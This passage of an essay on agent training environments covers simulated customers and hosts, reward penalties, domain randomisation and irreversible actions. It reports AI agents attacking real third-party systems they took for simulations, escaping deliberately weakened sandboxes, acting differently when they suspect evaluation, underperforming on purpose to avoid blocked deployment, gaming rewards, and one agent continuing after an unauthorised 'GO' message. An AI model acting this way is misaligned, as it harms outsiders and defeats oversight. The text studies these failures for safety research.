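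The incidents can't confirm that sandbox training taught the models to assume real systems are simulated. The models might have learned that assumption from human accounts of hacking contests, or just believed the prompt. Anthropic looked for a root cause in its training data and didn't find one. It did find biased reasoning in records of reinforcement learning, but the rate didn't rise during training, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Adding training environments aimed at alignment lowered the rate on a separate test, which shows that training can reduce biased reasoning but not that sandboxes caused it. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, only one of them in environments with reachable systems that belong to someone else, and compare how the two treat outsiders.

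No outsider has yet published a check on Anthropic's account. The company signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks, with access to records and staff. METR appears not to have published its findings by early November, and its other publications about Anthropic that autumn concern different matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from that document and call their review relatively lightweight. A November report by METR is also separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

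### When an agent should stop

Mythos 5 based its choice to continue or stop on whether its surroundings were more likely simulated than real. An agent that cares about outsiders should stop even when the chance that its surroundings are real is well below half.

Let p be the probability that the system is real, G the gain from finishing the task, and L the harm to others if the system is real. Suppose finishing is worth something only in the simulation, since a flag from the wrong company is worthless. Stopping is worth 0, and going on has an expected value of

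(1 − p) × G − p × L.

This is negative whenever p is greater than G / (G + L). If the harm would be 1,000 times the gain, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent.

Suppose the agent starts with odds of 1 to 999 that its surroundings are real, because its developer has told it that they aren't and developers are usually right. That already puts it almost exactly at the threshold. It then sees something that is 50 times more likely on a real system than in a simulation, such as a genuine security certificate. The odds become 50 to 999, a probability of 50/1,049, or about 4.8 percent. A simulation is still about 20 times more likely than a real system, but continuing now has an expected value of 0.95G − 47.7G, a loss of about 47 times what the agent hoped to gain.

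Out of 1,000 such runs, one is real and shows the sign, and about 20 of the 999 simulated runs show it too. An agent that stops whenever it sees the sign unnecessarily gives up about 20 simulated tasks, but it prevents one harm as bad as losing 1,000 tasks.

The result depends on the ratio of harm to gain, which someone has to judge.

| Harm if real, compared with the gain | Stop when the chance of reality exceeds | At 4.8 percent |
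|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 percent | Go on |
| 10 times | 9.1 percent | Go on |
| 100 times | 1 percent | Stop |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 percent | Stop |

In one replay, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target belonged to a real third party, and it answered 5 percent. Asked why it was continuing, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent at most. Even at 1 percent, continuing makes sense only if the harm is less than 99 times the gain. The gain was one flag in a practice exercise, and the possible harm was an attack on anyone who installed the package. The model had a reasonable defence that its next step, opening a throwaway account, did no damage in itself, and the harm to weigh is that of the step in question. But an agent that takes every harmless step of a harmful plan has more reason to finish when it reaches the last one, and Mythos 5 became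 less ready to admit possible harm as it got further into the plan.

An agent can bias the calculation by misjudging the evidence. If it sees a genuine certificate and concludes that the simulation must be very elaborate, it is treating a sign that is 50 times more likely in a real system as equally likely in a simulated one, and p stays at 0.1 percent no matter how many such signs appear. Mythos 5 did roughly this when it called its surroundings a very elaborate simulated internet. It also observed several times that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated, which is a reason to continue only if harm to a real system doesn't matter.

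An agent that can ask its operator whether a system is real has a better option than stopping. If asking loses the agent a tenth of the gain, G, and the chance that the system is real is 4.8 percent, asking is worth about 0.95G − 0.1G = 0.85G, compared with 0 for stopping and −47G for going on. In Anthropic's exercises, no human took part during the run, so the models had nobody to ask.

In its constitution for Claude (2026), which sets out how it wants its models to think and act, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal, to consider what the stakes would be if it were real, and to err on the side of caution. A model can follow this without deciding whether it is in a simulation. The incidents show that a model's conduct can depart far from its developer's guidance, though the replays suggest that the timing of a reminder also matters.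 When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time if it had taken three more turns since.

### Agents that notice they are being graded

An agent can also be right that it is in a test and behave differently because of it. OpenAI studied this in o3 during part of the model's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of attempts in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The training had included no such tests. Metagaming in general, such as reasoning about how a task will be scored, also rose on ordinary capability tests.

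Reasoning about being evaluated increased even where the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The incentive in the task seems to matter more. In one test, the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to underperform. Reasoning about being evaluated rose sharply over training in this version, but not in a version where a low score blocks deployment.

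Metagaming can accompany good or bad conduct. In one example, a model that was told not to use code for a calculation considered using it anyway, reasoned that somebody would see it, and complied. An evaluator would count this as obedience, but the model might disobey if it thought nobody was looking. OpenAI gives the example of a customer whose data is too sensitive to store, where a model might conclude that nobody will check its logs.

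After later training, which included work on alignment, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misconduct from 95.2 to 0.7 percent on a test that tempts the model to falsify records. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned better motives or learned not to write down its thoughts about the scorer. On the test where high scores block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and deliberate underperformance from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of its own staff's coding conversations and about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT turns, though these counts include only what the models wrote down.

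Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to behave well only when it seems to be under test. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put language models into four training games, each with a loophole. In one, a model could earn reward by complying with safety rules only in situations that looked like tests. The models often found the loopholes without being told about them, and their scores on the intended task sometimes stayed the same or improved. The exploits carried over to other settings to a limited extent and spread to models trained on the first model's outputs. Because the researchers built the loopholes in, the experiments show that this can happen but don't measure how often it happens in commercial training.

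Researchers and heavy users disagree about how far mistaking real systems for simulated ones explains the misconduct of 2026. Some say that, in their everyday experience, the same models that attacked outsiders in tests do ordinary programming work without trying anything similar. They think scoring by outcomes has taught the models to do whatever it takes when a situation looks like a graded episode, with a definite task and an answer stored somewhere, and that the models can usually tell such a situation from a conversation with a colleague. Others reply that the models also cheat fairly often in real programming work, especially when they work alone for hours on hard tasks. If so, the deciding factor might be how long an agent runs without hearing from a person.

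Anthropic's incidents fit both views, because the exercises had hidden answers and ran for roughly 10 to 34 hours without a human turn. The scope reminder's fading effect slightly favours the second view. If the look of a test triggers the mistake, the risk lies in real jobs that resemble one, such as making a set of checks pass. If time alone triggers it, any long unattended job carries the risk, including a week of booking rooms.

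### Realism and suspicion

Some builders respond by making their environments more convincing. Auriel, in *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly*, argues from experience that models notice details such as nonsense email addresses and then cheat, tailor their work to the rubric or put in little effort. Auriel advises filling environments with real brand guidelines, messy data and realistic infrastructure. The article gives no measurements, but the reasoning is plausible, since an agent that recognises the sandbox isn't practising the real job.

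More realistic sandboxes also make real systems harder to recognise. In the calculation, a genuine certificate was strong evidence of a real system because only 2 percent of simulations had one. If half of them did, a certificate would be only twice as likely on a real system as on a simulated one, and finding one would raise the chance that the system was real from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. With harm at 1,000 times the gain, the agent should still stop, but it would then stop in about half of its simulated runs, and no developer could train it that way. The agent would need to rely on something other than appearances, such as a list of the systems it may touch. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope in the prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether.

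Newer models do better on the tests Anthropic built after the incidents. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of attempts, compared with roughly 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true. Such a test can't show whether a model would stop if the company were real or would call that company simulated too.

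According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being evaluated, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. METR (2026) had recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness in its March review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6.

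Suspicion could distort the 3.1 percent in either direction. A model that is careful because it suspects it is being tested will do worse when it thinks nobody is checking, while one that is careless because it thinks nothing is real, as Mythos 5 seemed to be, might do better once it knows that people are affected. Comparing scenarios where Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion with those where it didn't would give a first indication of the effect, although the scenarios may differ in other ways and a model doesn't write down everything it suspects.

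## Adding simulated people, rules and penalties

A builder can make the lodging clone more like the real world in several ways. They can have a language model play the host, add penalties for breaking rules, vary the clone from one episode to the next, and lower the agent's reward for each change it makes that the task did not call for.

| Addition | Main cost | What the agent can learn | Typical failure |
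|---|---|---|---|
| Language models that play people | Model calls at every turn; attempts become harder to compare | To ask, explain and respond to reactions | Characters more patient and forthcoming than people |
| Rules with penalties | Someone must write each rule, record breaches and set a price | To respect limits that the task alone wouldn't teach | A price that is too low, too high or attached to the wrong event |
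| Random variation | More episodes; slower learning | Not to rely on one price, layout or delay | Anything the builder did not think to vary stays out |
| A penalty for any effect outside the task | A full record of changes, and a list of harmless ones | To leave little behind | Useful acts, such as asking a question, count as effects |

### How a simulated customer works

A simulated user is a language model that plays a customer, colleague or other person in the environment. Builders usually make one as in tau-bench, which tests agents on customer service for a shop and an airline. For each task, the builder writes an instruction describing one customer: who they are, what they want and what they will accept. On the lodging site, it might describe a traveller who needs two nights in December and would take a room without a kitchen if it cost under $90, but who will mention that option only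 if asked.

A standing prompt then makes the model write as that customer, one message at a time. The prompt in tau-bench also tells the model to reveal only what the current step needs and to invent nothing beyond the instruction. The customer model sees only its instruction and the conversation so far, while the agent has the company's database, tools and policies, so each must get information from the other. They exchange messages until the customer model ends the conversation.

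The reward depends only on the final state of the database, so the simulated customer's opinion of the service doesn't affect it. Nothing in the episode scores the customer model either, so a customer that behaves unrealistically can still appear in thousands of episodes.

### How closely simulated customers resemble people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced tau-bench's simulated customers with 451 adults recruited online, who played the same customers in the same 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, which let the researchers measure how much people differ from one another. The agent was always GPT-5.2. They then ran the tasks with 31 language models as customers and scored each model on a scale they call the User-Sim Index:

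USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

The four D terms cover the customer's style, how much information each message contains, how the customer handles uncertainty, and how it reacts when things go wrong. Each term averages the scores of several measured habits. If a habit measures M in the model and H in people, its score is 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H). For example, 49.0 percent of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3 percent of people's, so the score is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. ECE is the average gap between the agent's success rate with simulated customers and its rate with people, across five levels of difficulty. Eval measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

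People scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and one of the models trained to imitate people scored 46.9. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably better at playing a customer.

The simulated customers were too easy to serve. Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. The models tended to give all their details at once, and after a failure they often suggested another approach when a person would have complained. The agent succeeded with 63.6 percent of the human customers and up to 77.8 percent of the simulated ones. An agent that trains only with such simulated customers gets little practice at getting missing details from impatient people.

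Telling the model to be more like a person did not fix this. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Some of its habits became more like people's, but others became less so.

The reward also matched customers' judgments poorly. Customers judged as successful 70.6 percent of the conversations that earned 0, and judged as unsuccessful or only partly successful 33 percent of those that earned 1. If 63.6 percent of the conversations earned 1, the reward and the customer's judgment agreed about 53 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for two unrelated judgments with the same averages. Part of the disagreement comes from correct refusals, which a reward of 1 or 0 doesn't distinguish from other outcomes.

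The people in this study were also playing roles, and none of them lost a flight or paid for a return. Customers with their own money at risk may differ even more from the models, which is one reason to test agents in a real shop as well. The participants were mostly English speakers in the United States, and the results may not extend to other kinds of work.

### When a language model plays the whole environment

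Builders can also have a language model simulate the software, as in *SWE-World*, where a model predicts what a program would output. They then don't need to build a site, because the model generates the reply to each click. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this on 400 single steps from 167 environments that run as ordinary code. For each step, the researchers gave the model the full current state, the agent's action and the code that would carry it out. The model had to predict the reply the agent would see and every change to the stored data. The researchers compared its answer with what the code did.

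All seven models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did almost perfectly when the action changed nothing. When something changed, they got the new state right in 10 to 23 percent of cases. Accuracy ranged from 36 to 72 percent with a single change, but no model exceeded 4 percent with five.

Many of the mistakes would be invisible to an agent. On steps with three or more changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50 to 64 percent of the cases where they got the state wrong. One common error was to leave out an action's side effects, which usually include any effects on bystanders. When an agent cancels a room, the site might change the booking's status, free two nights on the calendar, refund the guest and reduce the host's payout. A model simulating the site could correctly report "booking cancelled" but leave the host's payout unchanged.

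The test was strict in requiring exact matches, even though some values, such as the time on a clock, can't be predicted without running the code. The models also answered without extended reasoning, and some difficulty levels had only four to six examples. The test was lenient in giving the model a correct copy of the state at every step, whereas a model that simulates a long episode usually has to remember it. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task reached 45.3 percent overall, against 42.3 percent for the best of the seven, and it also failed on steps with five or more changes. For anything a reward depends on, a builder is better off keeping the records in ordinary code and using language models only for what the simulated people write.

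### Adding a host to the lodging clone

The model simulating a host needs its own instruction, which could describe a woman who rents out two rooms, relies on weekend bookings, and has just turned away another guest for the nights the agent reserved. Each time the agent cancels, the host model receives a notice and can write to the agent, complain to the platform or do nothing. Her response gives the clone a variable that depends on how the agent treats her.

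The builder still has to decide whether a complaint lowers the reward. If it doesn't, the agent can carry on despite complaints, since policy B, which reserves six rooms and cancels five, still scores 0.96 against 0.90 for policy A, which books only one. If it does, the total penalty depends on how often the simulated host complains. Suppose each complaint lowers the reward by 0.1, and real hosts complain about one cancellation in three while the simulated host complains about one in ten. With real hosts, B would lose about 0.17 on average (5 × 0.1 / 3) and score well below A. With the simulated host, B loses only 0.05 on average and still beats A by 0.91 to 0.90.

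In Zhou and colleagues' study, simulated customers used less accusatory language than people did, and GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did, by 18 percent of the scale. A host played by similar models would probably err by forgiving too much.

Training can also teach an agent to manage the host's mood. A warm apology with each cancellation might halve complaints without reducing the host's losses. It is hard to learn from simulated people how well this would work on real ones. When Anthropic tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns, the result fell within the range linked to one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated and partly because the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models.

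A simulated host whose mood varies from one attempt to the next also adds noise to the rewards. The builder can set the host's reactions in advance, which makes the host less like a person, or run more attempts to average out the noise.

### Tests with simulated third parties

OpenAgentSafety, by Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025), tests agents in an isolated copy of an office with a real browser, command line, file system and messaging software. Language models play colleagues and customers, whose aims may conflict with the user's. The benchmark has more than 350 tasks, and five models behaved unsafely in between 51.2 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 72.7 percent (o3-mini) of those that the researchers classed as vulnerable. Those models are now old. The researchers also wrote a hazard into each situation, so the rates are not an estimate of how often agents cause harm in an ordinary office.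 Such a test also has no obvious way to include a stranger who never sends a message.

Simulated societies go further. The start-up Emergence AI ran five simulated worlds for up to 15 days, which Fortune (2026) describes as one each for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini and one for a mixture of models. Each world had ten agents with fixed occupations, among them an engineer, a conflict mediator and a risk researcher. The makers counted crimes, deaths, votes in a community council and blog posts. Euronews (2026) and Fortune give these results for the four worlds with a single model:

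| Model | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | A largely stable democratic society |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All agents died within seven days because they neglected to survive |
| Gemini 3 Flash | More than 680 | Crime was still rising when the run ended |
| Grok 4.1 | 183 | All agents died within four days |

Grok's world had 183 crimes in four days, or about 46 a day, and Gemini's had 680 in 15 days, or about 45 a day. The two worlds therefore had nearly the same crime rate, though Gemini's lasted longer. GPT-5 Mini's agents committed almost no crimes, but this may be weak evidence that they respected others, since they also failed to do what they needed to stay alive.

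In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the makers say that a world like this is the best way to find out how AI can behave in reality, and they compare ordinary tests to exams. They are right that duration matters, because an agent in a short task never meets someone it wronged last week. But with one run per model, it is impossible to tell the model's character from luck, and the only victims were other agents, which lost nothing outside the simulation. A commentary on the project, *Emergence World*, adds that the makers designed the tools and incentives, and that nobody outside had audited the experiment when it came out. Running each world ten times, and again without the incentives for crime, would show how much of the difference in behavior comes from the models.

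### Randomising what the builder can't measure

In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested an early form of domain randomisation at the University of Sussex. In a simulator, they developed controllers that would let a small wheeled robot avoid obstacles and find a light, using artificial evolution, a search that repeatedly keeps and varies the best candidates. The real robot behaved much like the simulated one when the simulator had about as much random noise as the real sensors and motors. The match was worse when the noise levels differed.

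Jakobi argued in 1997 that a simulator could be crude and incomplete, as long as its builder chose a small set of features for the controller to rely on and randomised everything else from trial to trial. Any controller that succeeded reliably would then have learned to ignore the rest. Controllers trained this way worked on real robots, including one that had to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues popularised the name domain randomisation for a similar method, which they used to train a vision system on images with random textures.

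The method works when the lodging clone has a wrong value. Suppose the real site charges the user a fee for each cancellation and the builder doesn't know how much. If the clone charges nothing, training favours B, which is worth $48 to the user against $45 for A. If the clone draws the fee at random between $0 and $20 for each episode and subtracts it from the reward, B is worth $48 − 5 × $10 = −$2 on average, and training favours A. If the real fee is $4, B is worth $28, so the agent learned the better policy even though the average fee in training was 2.5 times the real one.

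The host's loss is different because the clone has no setting for it. A builder can add one and randomise it, but only if they think to consider the host.

Jakobi argued that a simulator can be incomplete, but he was writing about robots that had to complete a task, and nobody's interests depended on the features he randomised. The same technique could make an agent worse at noticing people. For example, a builder might fill the clone's pages with random banners so that the agent isn't distracted by advertising. If the agent learns that banners never matter, it could ignore one on the real site saying that the owner forbids automated bookings.

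### A penalty for any effect outside the task

A builder can subtract from the reward for every change beyond the one the task required, instead of listing harms. AppWorld similarly tests for unwanted changes. On the lodging clone, the builder would first have to keep cancelled bookings in the records, since the clone currently deletes them. With a penalty of 0.02 for each extra record, B's five cancellations would lower its reward by 0.10 to 0.86, below A's 0.90, without the builder having to consider hosts in particular.

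The same penalty also discourages acts that the host would welcome. If the agent asks her whether the room has step-free access and she replies, the site stores two more records, which lowers the agent's reward by 0.04. Asking then increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct booking by more than four percentage points, so training would favour guessing. Exempting messages solves that problem but leaves rude or false messages unpenalised. The builder then has to decide case by case which effects are harmless, much as with a tolerant scorer.

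Counting records also treats all effects as equal, so a cancellation the night before arrival counts the same as a bookmark. Researchers have proposed instead penalising the agent for the options its action closes off, which matters most when the action can't be undone. If simulated people also write to the database, the scoring program has to separate their changes from the agent's, or the agent may learn to stop those people from doing anything.

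### Teaching agents to stay in bounds and to stop

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face led OpenAI to train its models on conduct. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new environments for long tasks, in which the agent must keep to its original task and permissions after encountering new tools, exposed credentials or persuasive fellow agents. Other environments teach models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. During the intrusion, one agent recognised that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

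Unlike most others, these environments would include something the agent can reach but should leave alone. OpenAI gave no measurements with the announcement, though it was already using many of the advances in its next models.

OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent worked as well as whether it finished. These graders reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which addresses the incentive to cheat on impossible tasks. In the earlier example, probing the environment succeeded on an impossible task half the time, so its average reward was 0.5, while honest work earned 0. If a correct report that the task is broken earns 1, training favours reporting over probing, provided the grader recognises such reports more than half the time.

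The grader can also wrongly accept a claim that a possible task is broken. If it does so with probability f, and the agent solves the task with probability p, giving up earns more than trying whenever f is greater than p. Some builders accept tasks that a model solves only 2 or 3 percent of the time. On those tasks, a grader that wrongly accepts 5 percent of claims teaches the agent to give up. To avoid that, OpenAI would need to know reliably which tasks are impossible.

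O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. The four newest models reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, they misused what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6 percent, compared with 25.8 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic built the scenarios to be tempting, so the rates don't estimate how often this happens in everyday use, as Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out. Here too, the newer models often suspected a test.

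### Setting the host penalty

The most direct remedy for the lodging clone is to subtract a fixed amount from the agent's reward each time it cancels a booking. A second kind of task shows what happens when that amount is wrong. After the agent has booked a room, the user's dates change, and the user asks it to cancel and book other nights. An agent that does so succeeds 90 percent of the time, which is worth $45, and causes one cancellation. An agent that ignores the request earns nothing.

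The table shows each policy's average reward in dollars, where a success is worth $50 and a cancellation really costs a host $15.

| Penalty per cancellation | Policy A | Policy B | Cancelling when the user asks | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45 | $48 | $45 | Six reservations |
| $0.50 (too low) | $45 | $45.50 | $44.50 | Six reservations, but more slowly |
| $15 (the host's real loss) | $45 | −$27 | $30 | One reservation; cancels on request |
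| $50 (too high) | $45 | −$202 | −$5 | One reservation; ignores the request |

A penalty that is slightly too low only delays the bad behaviour. A 50-cent penalty shrinks B's advantage from 0.06 to 0.01, so the idealised update needs about 919 steps instead of 153 to take B from 1 to 99 percent of the agent's behaviour. After a long enough training run, hosts are as badly off as if there had been no penalty. An evaluator who looked at step 200 might wrongly conclude that the penalty had worked.

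Any penalty between $0.60 and $45 produces the right conduct in both tasks, so a builder who believes that hosts lose $5 and a host who claims $30 can still want the same training. The amount matters more when the agent can choose when to reserve a second room. Suppose that in a few tasks it can't tell which of two rooms is right, and reserving both would raise its chance of success by 20 percentage points, which is worth $10. The second reservation is then worthwhile if the penalty is $8 but not if it is $15.

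A penalty attached to the wrong event can have no effect. The clone checks only whether the right room is booked, so an agent could reserve six rooms and cancel none of them. It would still earn 0.96 with no penalty, while the user paid for five empty rooms. Penalizing extra records would catch this, as would requiring that no other booking exists. A flat penalty also ignores timing. The agent loses the same amount for cancelling an hour after booking as for cancelling the night before the stay, when the host has the least chance of finding another guest.

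### Who decides the penalty

Whoever writes the scoring program currently chooses the figure. That person works for an AI developer or for a company that sells environments to one, and the hosts are not customers of either. The developer also has a commercial reason to prefer a low figure, because an agent that reserves freely succeeds slightly more often.

Hosts know their losses best, but they have the opposite incentive, to overstate them, since a high penalty costs them nothing. Platforms' records of how often cancelled rooms are rebooked, and at what price, would give a better estimate than either side's claims. A platform's own cancellation fee is easier to obtain, but it reflects what the platform thinks guests will tolerate as well as what hosts lose. Courts set damages only after harm has happened, as in the Air Canada case, where the amount was based on one traveller's fare.

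To set the penalty, a developer could start with the platform's records, ask hosts what the records miss, and publish the amount so that outsiders can dispute it. Even a carefully chosen penalty would not compensate anyone, because it is only a deduction from the agent's reward during training. If the agent later decides that a second reservation is worth a $15 penalty, no host receives the $15.

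Some people would object to assigning any number to the host's loss, because she never agreed to accept that loss in exchange for something else. Action shielding would suit them better, since a program can block a second reservation without an estimate of what hosts lose. If the user changed dates, the agent could still cancel the first room and book another.

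## Teaching caution about actions that cannot be undone

An action is irreversible if its effects can't be undone, or if undoing them takes far more effort or money than the action did. A host who loses a booking can look for another guest, and a fee can cover part of her loss. But if the agent posts her home address on a public page, it can't make strangers who saw the address forget it. Agents in training rarely have a reason to treat irreversible actions differently, because resetting the sandbox undoes every action.

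### What makes an action irreversible

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, whoever is acting must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. Each kind of irreversible action breaks at least one of these conditions.

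| Action | Why it can't be undone | What a reset does |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | No copy exists, or the agent can't write it back | Reloads the files from the starting copy |
| Disclosure of a secret | Somebody outside knows it | Starts again with nobody knowing it |
| Publication | Strangers may have copied it or acted on it | Removes the page |
| Payment | The money now belongs to someone who must agree to return it | Restores the old balance |
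| Message that people have read | The readers may already have acted on it | Empties the outbox and gives simulated readers a blank memory |
| Harm to a person | Injury, distress and lost time stay with the person | Usually nothing, because the simulator has no variable for the harm |

A reset meets all three conditions because sandbox builders keep a complete copy of the starting state, a program writes it back, and nobody outside is watching. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own state, meaning its context and beliefs, from the state of the world. Developers can always roll back the agent's state by cutting text from its context, but they can only partly roll back the state of the world. In a sandbox, they can roll back both completely.

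Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. A refundable payment may be compensable if a further step reaches a result that everyone accepts at a known cost. They labelled 536 tools, 115 of them as irreversible and 18 as compensable. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance, the new ratings matched 75 of 148 labels and were stricter for 67. Some of the disagreement was over whether to assume that outsiders had noticed a change.

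Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the machine. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web page, closed the tab without saving, and reopened it. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text typed into a more elaborate kind of editor was lost in all three.

Undoing an action can also do damage. In tests on text files, restoring the copy from before the agent's edit always erased a later edit by someone else. A more careful procedure merged the two versions when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they touched the same line. An agent that works alone in a sandbox doesn't encounter this problem, because nobody else edits the files.

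### A loss that costs one episode

Suppose an agent works in a workspace that holds a company's project files. It succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks if it checks what a folder contains before clearing it. A shortcut, clearing the folder with one broad command, raises success by 2 percentage points but has a 1 percent chance of destroying the whole workspace. In training, the next episode starts from a fresh copy, so the destruction costs at most the reward for the current episode. The average change in reward is

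0.02 − 0.01 × 1 = +0.01,

and training favours the shortcut. In deployment, the company would have used the workspace for later work. If it is worth as much as 500 completed tasks, the average change in value is

0.02 − 0.01 × 500 = −4.98.

Each use of the shortcut then loses the company nearly five tasks' worth of value on average, for a gain of one fiftieth of a task. The shortcut makes sense only if the workspace is worth less than two tasks.

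A test in the same sandbox would probably not reveal the danger. If the agent destroyed the workspace in 1 percent of tasks, it would have about a 32 percent chance of never doing so in 112 tasks, the size of the REAL test (0.99¹¹²). If it did so once, that would count as one more failed task in the score.

The builder could subtract 500 from the reward whenever the workspace is destroyed, which would make the average in training match the average in deployment. But if the shortcut is 1 percent of the agent's behaviour and each update uses 128 episodes, the agent destroys a workspace only about once in 78 updates. The agent has to learn from a rare, very large penalty, and until the first one occurs the shortcut looks like an improvement. The builder also has to anticipate the loss and put a value on it, as with the penalty for cancelling on a host.

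### Old safety tests with language models

Researchers studied this problem before language-model agents existed. AI Safety Gridworlds (Leike et al., 2017) is a set of nine small grid worlds. In several of them, the agent sees one score while the researchers keep a hidden one that also reflects how safely it behaved. In one world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable.

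Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these worlds into text and gave them to four language models without stating the goal or the safety rule. In the box world, every model's hidden score was 6 to 10 points below its visible score, on a scale with a maximum of about 45. GPT-5-mini, for example, had a visible score of 41.2 and a hidden score of 34.8. The gap is weak evidence of carelessness, since nobody had told the models that the box's position mattered. Çağatan and Zhao did not train any models in the box world.

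They did train smaller open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in four other worlds. In one, the agent must cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water, which ends the episode. The four large models nearly solved this world without training. Training taught most of the small ones to walk into the water more often. Each step costs a point, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering for a long time. The models had probably mistaken water for the goal, since both end the episode. In one of three runs, the largest of the small models learned to reach the goal instead.

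Drowning had little consequence for these models because the next episode started on dry land. In another world, a supervisor punishes the use of a forbidden shortcut only when present, and the trained models learned to take the shortcut. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this learning but did not prevent it, and a longer memory of past steps did not help.

### Letting damage last

A builder can make the loss of a workspace matter by running several tasks in the same workspace before resetting it. If the agent destroys the workspace, it fails all the remaining tasks. On an intact workspace, the careful agent earns 0.90 per task and the agent that takes the shortcut earns 0.91, which already includes the 0.01 it loses when it destroys the workspace. Over n tasks, the careful agent earns 0.90n in total, and the other earns

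0.91 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) / 0.01.

| Tasks before a reset | Careful agent | Agent that takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 3.60 | 3.59 |
| 10 | 9.00 | 8.70 |
| 50 | 45.00 | 35.94 |

Four tasks in a row are enough to reverse the incentive, even though the real workspace is worth 500, but only if the algorithm adds up the rewards over the whole sequence. If it scores each task separately and compares attempts that start from the same state, every attempt in a ruined workspace earns 0, so the agent learns nothing from the comparison and the shortcut keeps its advantage of 0.01. Training on whole sequences is slower, because ten tasks produce one score instead of ten.

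Removing resets altogether can stop an agent from learning. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained a simulated robot to catch a ball in a cup without ever resetting it. Once the robot had caught the ball, it earned the most reward by keeping the ball in the cup, so it never practised catching a ball that started below the cup. A builder who lets damage persist must therefore keep giving the agent new tasks.

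This remedy also depends on the damage making the agent's own later tasks harder, as losing the workspace does. If the agent leaks a customer's address or sends a cruel message, its next task is as easy as before, and the reward for the sequence doesn't change.

### Learning to go back

Eysenbach and colleagues wanted to train robots without having a person put everything back after each attempt. Their method trains two policies together, a forward policy that does the task and a reset policy that returns to the starting state. It works as follows:

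1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy estimates how well it could get back to the start after that action. If its reward is 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, this estimate is the probability that it will succeed.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over.
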